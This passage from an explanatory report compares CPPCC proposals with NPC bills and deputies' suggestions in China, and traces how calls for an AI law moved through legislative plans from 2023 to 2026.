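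Proposals from earlier years could have played a part. In its announcement, which zgm.cn reposted, the cyberspace administration said the public had widely called for faster legislation, stronger technical supervision and more responsibility for platforms, and that the measures responded to public concern. CPPCC members may well have been among those calling for this. But the announcement's explanation of the reasons for the measures doesn't mention the CPPCC, and many others were complaining about fake content at the time.

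Even when a policy follows a proposal, both may result from the leadership's agenda. Members choose subjects already on that agenda, and ministries work on the same subjects because of it. Ministries also hear similar requests through other channels. MLex's *China data regulator weighs industry proposals on AI, data infrastructure* (2026) reports that in late August 2026 Liu Liehong met seven companies that wanted common data standards and public data infrastructure for robots, and said that the data administration would consider their ideas. If the administration later sets such standards, both the companies and any CPPCC member who asked for them could claim credit.

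The reply procedure makes the problem worse, because a department can cite anything it has done by the time it writes its reply. The education ministry's AI plan is dated 2 April 2026, three days after the CPPCC handed over that year's proposals. Five bodies had to agree on the text, so most of the drafting must have happened before the handover. The ministry could still truthfully cite the plan in its replies to members who had written in March about AI in schools.

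Better evidence that a proposal influenced a policy would be a specific provision that appears in the proposal and the final policy but not in the department's earlier draft. Such a comparison is sometimes possible. For the dataset plan, the data administration published a draft for comment on 15 April 2026 and the final version on 8 June. Someone with the text of a relevant proposal could check whether any of its ideas were added between those dates, although a company that commented on the draft might have suggested the same change.

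### What outsiders cannot see

Most of the material for such comparisons is not public. The March 2026 reports don't even give the number of AI proposals. They count proposals under five broad headings (the economy, politics, culture, society and the environment), and AI proposals could fall under several of these. One about robots would count as economic and one about schools as social, while one about writers' copyright might count as cultural. Readers therefore can't work out AI's share of the proposals from the published totals.

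The CPPCC publishes only part of what it receives. He Baoxiang reported more than 2,000 published excerpts from proposals, compared with 5,061 proposals filed, and an excerpt may leave out the request that a ministry refused. The Committee on Proposals also published a book of selected proposals and replies, according to the CPPCC National Committee, and more than 80 "proposal stories". He Baoxiang said the coverage includes in-depth reports on typical cases in which proposals made a difference. Cases in which a ministry did nothing are less likely to appear, so these publications probably make the system look more effective than it is.

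Newspapers fill some of the gap, but they often report a member's opinion without saying whether it became a proposal. Xinhua's *CPPCC member warns against 'intellectual laziness' as AI reshapes education* (2026) reports that Xu Kun, the president of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told reporters on 11 March 2026 that students who rely on AI could fall into "intellectual laziness". He may have made this the subject of a proposal or only been answering a question. In an interview with China Electronics News, He Han, the head of a digital entertainment company, made three detailed recommendations, including a national plan for robots that use AI, but the newspaper didn't report whether he had submitted them or whether the committee had filed them.

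A member gets publicity for a proposal regardless of what the committee does with it. Reporters often cover CPPCC members and NPC deputies in the same article, as China Daily did in its piece on AI regulation, even though the two groups' requests go through different procedures.

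## How CPPCC proposals differ from NPC bills and deputies' suggestions

News reports in English often use "proposal" for three different documents. A CPPCC proposal (提案) offers advice. An NPC bill (议案) asks the legislature to act, nearly always by making or amending a law. A deputy's suggestion (建议) comes from an NPC member but, much like a CPPCC proposal, goes to a ministry or other body for an answer. Even in Chinese, the terms for the first two differ by only one character.

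| | CPPCC proposal | NPC bill | Deputy's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit it | CPPCC members and constituent bodies | State bodies, a delegation, or a group of deputies | NPC deputies |
| Signatures | One is enough | At least 30 for a group of deputies | One is enough |
| Subject | Public policy | Matters for the NPC to decide, nearly always a law | Any area of public work |
| Who examines it | Committee on Proposals, then a handling unit | The Presidium, usually with a special committee | A handling unit |
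| Can it reach a vote? | No | Yes, if the Presidium puts it on the agenda | No |
| Duty to reply | The handling unit must answer a filed proposal in writing | The special committee must consult the sponsors and inform them of progress | The handling unit must answer |
| Basis | The CPPCC's charter and regulations | Legislation Law and Deputies Law | Deputies Law |
| Recent number | 5,992 in the year to March 2026 | 269 at the March 2025 session | 9,160 at the same session, 150 later |

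The NPC figures come from *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告* (2026), the annual work report of the NPC Standing Committee. The Standing Committee does most of the NPC's work between the March sessions, including passing most laws. Deputies submitted about 34 suggestions for every bill, so if a deputy tells a reporter about an idea for AI policy and has formally submitted it, it was probably as a suggestion.

### The steps for a bill

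The Legislation Law, as amended in 2023, sets out what happens to a bill that would make or change a law at the full NPC session:

1. A sponsor submits the bill with a draft text and an explanation of why the law is necessary and feasible. The sponsor can be a state body such as the State Council or the Supreme People's Court, a delegation (for example, all the deputies from one province), or at least 30 deputies acting together.
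2. The Presidium, the group of deputies that runs the session, considers the bill. The law says that the Presidium "decides to place" a state body's bill on the agenda, but for a bill from deputies it "decides whether" to do so.
3. The Presidium can first refer a deputies' bill to one of the NPC's special committees, each of which covers a field such as finance or education. The committee can invite the sponsors to its meeting.
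4. The committee reports on whether the bill should go on the agenda, and the Presidium decides.
5. If the bill gets that far, the delegations and committees examine it, the Constitution and Law Committee revises the text, and the full NPC votes. The bill needs a majority of all deputies, including those who are absent.

In practice, deputies' bills tend to stop at the fourth step. The Presidium sent all 269 bills from the March 2025 session to special committees, whose reports reached the Standing Committee in October and December. By then the session had closed, so the committees could no longer help get a bill on that session's agenda. They mainly advise on whether a future legislative plan should include the subject.

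The laws that the full NPC does vote on usually come from its Standing Committee. All three draft laws before the March 2026 session did, as did the 2025 amendment of the Deputies Law. Li Hongzhong (2025), a vice-chairman of the Standing Committee, described the amendment's history when he presented the draft to the NPC. Two of the Standing Committee's working bodies began drafting it in early 2024. The Politburo Standing Committee approved the approach in principle that October, and the NPC Standing Committee reviewed the draft in November and again in December. When the delegations discussed it in March 2025, the Constitution and Law Committee made 16 changes in response to their comments and others'. Deputies could still influence the wording, but officials had already settled most of the content.

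### Why most deputies' bills go no further

Many bills are for laws that someone is already drafting. In 2023 the Presidium referred 37 bills to the NPC's Supervisory and Judicial Committee (2023). The committee consulted the relevant ministries, courts and prosecutors, reviewed each bill at a meeting in September, and found that 32 of the 37 concerned eight projects already in the Standing Committee's five-year or annual legislative plans. The Standing Committee approved the committee's report on 24 October.

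Seventeen of those 32 bills proposed the same law, on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors. In all, 495 deputies and two whole delegations backed them. The committee was in charge of drafting that law and promised to draw on the bills, so they served as comments on its work. The draft had its first reading in October 2025.

Two more bills, from the Ningxia and Hainan delegations, proposed changes to the law on public order offences. Revising that law had been a project of the previous Standing Committee, and the State Council had already sent a draft to the new Standing Committee by the time the committee reported. The Standing Committee passed the revision in June 2025. According to He Baoxiang, CPPCC proposals on school bullying had also contributed to this law. Deputies, CPPCC members and ministries all supplied ideas for the revision, so it cannot be credited to any one group.

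The remaining five bills received less support. The committee recommended putting two in an annual plan at a suitable time. For the other three, it wanted to see how existing rules worked before considering legislation. One of the three, from 31 deputies, would have let people under investigation by the anti-corruption authorities hire a lawyer. The committee in effect refused this for the time being, calling the idea useful for reference but saying that the detailed regulations of 2021 should be in force for longer first.

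The overlap with existing plans varied between committees. For the same session, the Constitution and Law Committee reported that the five-year plan listed or otherwise provided for the subjects of 49 of its 56 bills. The finance and economics committee found an overlap in only 18 of 51 bills, and the education, science, culture and public health committee in 19 of 44. Across all committees, the Standing Committee gave these results for the 269 bills from 2025:

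| Status of the subject by March 2026 | Bills |
|---|---|
| The Standing Committee had passed the law | 19 |
| A draft was before the Standing Committee or the NPC | 30 |
| The law was in a legislative plan | 121 |
| None of these | 99 |

Not all of the 19 bills in the first row were successes for their sponsors. One asked for a law to promote private business. The Standing Committee passed that law in April 2025, at its first meeting after the March session. This was the draft's third reading, so the first two must have taken place before the deputies submitted their bill.

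The number of signatures on a bill isn't a good measure of its support, either. Thirty deputies are about 1 percent of the NPC, and sponsors often stop collecting signatures once they have enough. Of the 40 bills sent to the social development committee in 2023, 26 had exactly 30 or 31 signatures.

A bill can still have a delayed effect, because the Legislation Law requires the Standing Committee to study deputies' bills and suggestions seriously when it draws up its legislative plans. If a subject is not yet in a plan, getting it into one is a more realistic aim than getting a vote on the bill.

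### The closest NPC counterpart to a proposal

A deputy's suggestion works much more like a CPPCC proposal than a bill does. One deputy can submit it, during or between sessions. A department then has to consider it and reply, but can turn it down. The same State Council departments answer both suggestions and proposals, and often discuss them at the same meetings, as MIIT did in July 2026.

Both systems also pick out some requests for closer attention. In April 2025 the NPC chose 23 subjects covering 231 suggestions and assigned a special committee to follow up on each subject. One subject, the use of AI in manufacturing, covered ten suggestions. MIIT was the lead unit, and the finance and economics committee was responsible for checking on progress.

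Deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals differ mainly in their legal basis. A national law, the Deputies Law, governs suggestions, while the CPPCC's own charter and regulations govern proposals. According to Li, the law's 2025 amendment spelled out several stages in handling suggestions. The Standing Committee's offices assign suggestions to the responsible bodies and, along with the special committees, press for results. The offices or the responsible bodies then report to the Standing Committee, and the report goes to all deputies at the next full session. For bills, the amendment requires special committees to consult the sponsors and keep them informed.

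This gives a deputy more leverage than a CPPCC member, at least on paper, because a ministry accounts for its replies to a body that can appoint and dismiss its minister. In December 2025 the NDRC reported to the Standing Committee on how it had handled suggestions, and 20 other bodies, including the Supreme People's Court, submitted written reports. But the law guarantees a deputy only an answer, and writing one is probably much the same daily work for a ministry as answering a CPPCC proposal.

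The NPC also publishes a breakdown of the answers. The Standing Committee counted 8,093 replies to suggestions from the 2025 session:

| Result | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Solved, or adopted at least in part | 59.5% |
| To be largely solved within the year | 2.5% |
| Existing rules already cover it | 10.7% |
| To be largely solved within three years, or in a longer-term plan | 2.7% |
| Hard to solve now, but useful for reference | 23.1% |
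| Impossible under current law, policy or conditions | 1.5% |

The official summary combines the first four rows to report that 75.4 percent of the problems had been solved or would be solved step by step. That figure is generous because it counts partial adoption as success, and because a deputy who is told that a rule already exists may have made the suggestion because the rule wasn't working. Even so, the breakdown is more informative than the CPPCC's 99.9 percent completion rate, which counts every answer alike.

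### The call for an AI law

Bills leave the clearest public record of the three routes because the special committees publish each bill's number, lead sponsor and official response. In March 2023, 30 deputies from Shaanxi province, led by Fang Lan, submitted bill No. 271, which called for an AI law. They argued that problems such as privacy leaks and ethical risks persisted despite the government's efforts to regulate AI. They wanted the law to protect basic human rights and values, set ethical standards, create a system of supervision and review, and promote international cooperation and common standards.

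The education, science, culture and public health committee responded that December. It noted that Shanghai and Shenzhen had passed local AI regulations in 2022 and that seven central departments had issued interim rules on generative AI in July 2023. The State Council had put an AI law in its 2023 legislative plan, and its departments were studying questions such as privacy and who should be liable for harm. The committee promised to do more research, urge those departments to consider the bill, and seek a place for the law in the Standing Committee's annual plan "when conditions are ripe".

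The answer was favorable, but it doesn't show that the bill put the law on the State Council's list. The committee didn't say it had, and regulators and two cities had been writing AI rules without prompting from Fang's group.

An NPC deputy without 29 co-signers could have made the same request in a suggestion, and a CPPCC member could have made it in a proposal. Either would have gone to a department for a reply. The department could have said that it was studying the matter, or worked the idea into a draft for the State Council to send to the NPC, but it couldn't have promised a vote.

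Deputies submitted five more bills for an AI law at the 2025 session, under slightly different titles. The Standing Committee counted all five among the 121 whose subjects were already in a legislative plan. That sounds like a big advance on 2023, but the official documents show slower progress:

| Date | Document | Position of the AI law |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | State Council legislative plan | Includes an AI law |
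| December 2023 | Education committee's report | Should enter the Standing Committee's annual plan when conditions are ripe |
| April 2025 | Standing Committee's work priorities | "Strengthen legislative research" on AI and other new fields |
| March 2026 | Standing Committee's work report | More legislative research on AI |
| May 2026 | State Council legislative plan | Speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI |
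| May 2026 | Standing Committee's legislative plan | Research and drafting, with review if circumstances allow |

The Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度工作要点* (2025), its list of work priorities, mentions AI in the same sentence as self-driving vehicles, drones and other low-altitude aviation, and space. It separately lists the laws the committee intended to make or amend that year, and an AI law is not among them. A subject can apparently be "in a plan" before officials have decided what kind of law they want.

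The wording became more definite on 11 May 2026, when both legislative plans came out. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026) quotes the two plans and interviews Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He explained that the Standing Committee had made the law a "preparatory" item, which it reviews only if a draft is ready. He thought China had been right to begin with narrow rules for particular uses of AI, and should pass a general law once it understood the technology, its uses and the existing regulations well enough. He wanted the law to emphasise support for innovation and give companies more room to experiment. Fang's bill had put more weight on rights, ethics and supervision, so people who support "an AI law" can have quite different aims.

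The latest official statement came from the NDRC. CCTV News's *信息量密集！围绕人工智能 多部门最新部署* (2026), published on 1 August, lists the commission's plans for AI, which include speeding up the AI law and building systems for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The list gives no date for a draft law.

CPPCC members had asked for risk monitoring and early warnings at their meeting on "AI Plus" the day before, with NDRC officials present. A day is too short for that meeting to have produced the commission's plans, though members may have made similar requests earlier, as Fang's group did in 2023. Even a close match between the eventual law and Fang's bill would be weak evidence that the bill influenced it, because the bill's requests were so broad that almost any AI law would meet most of them.
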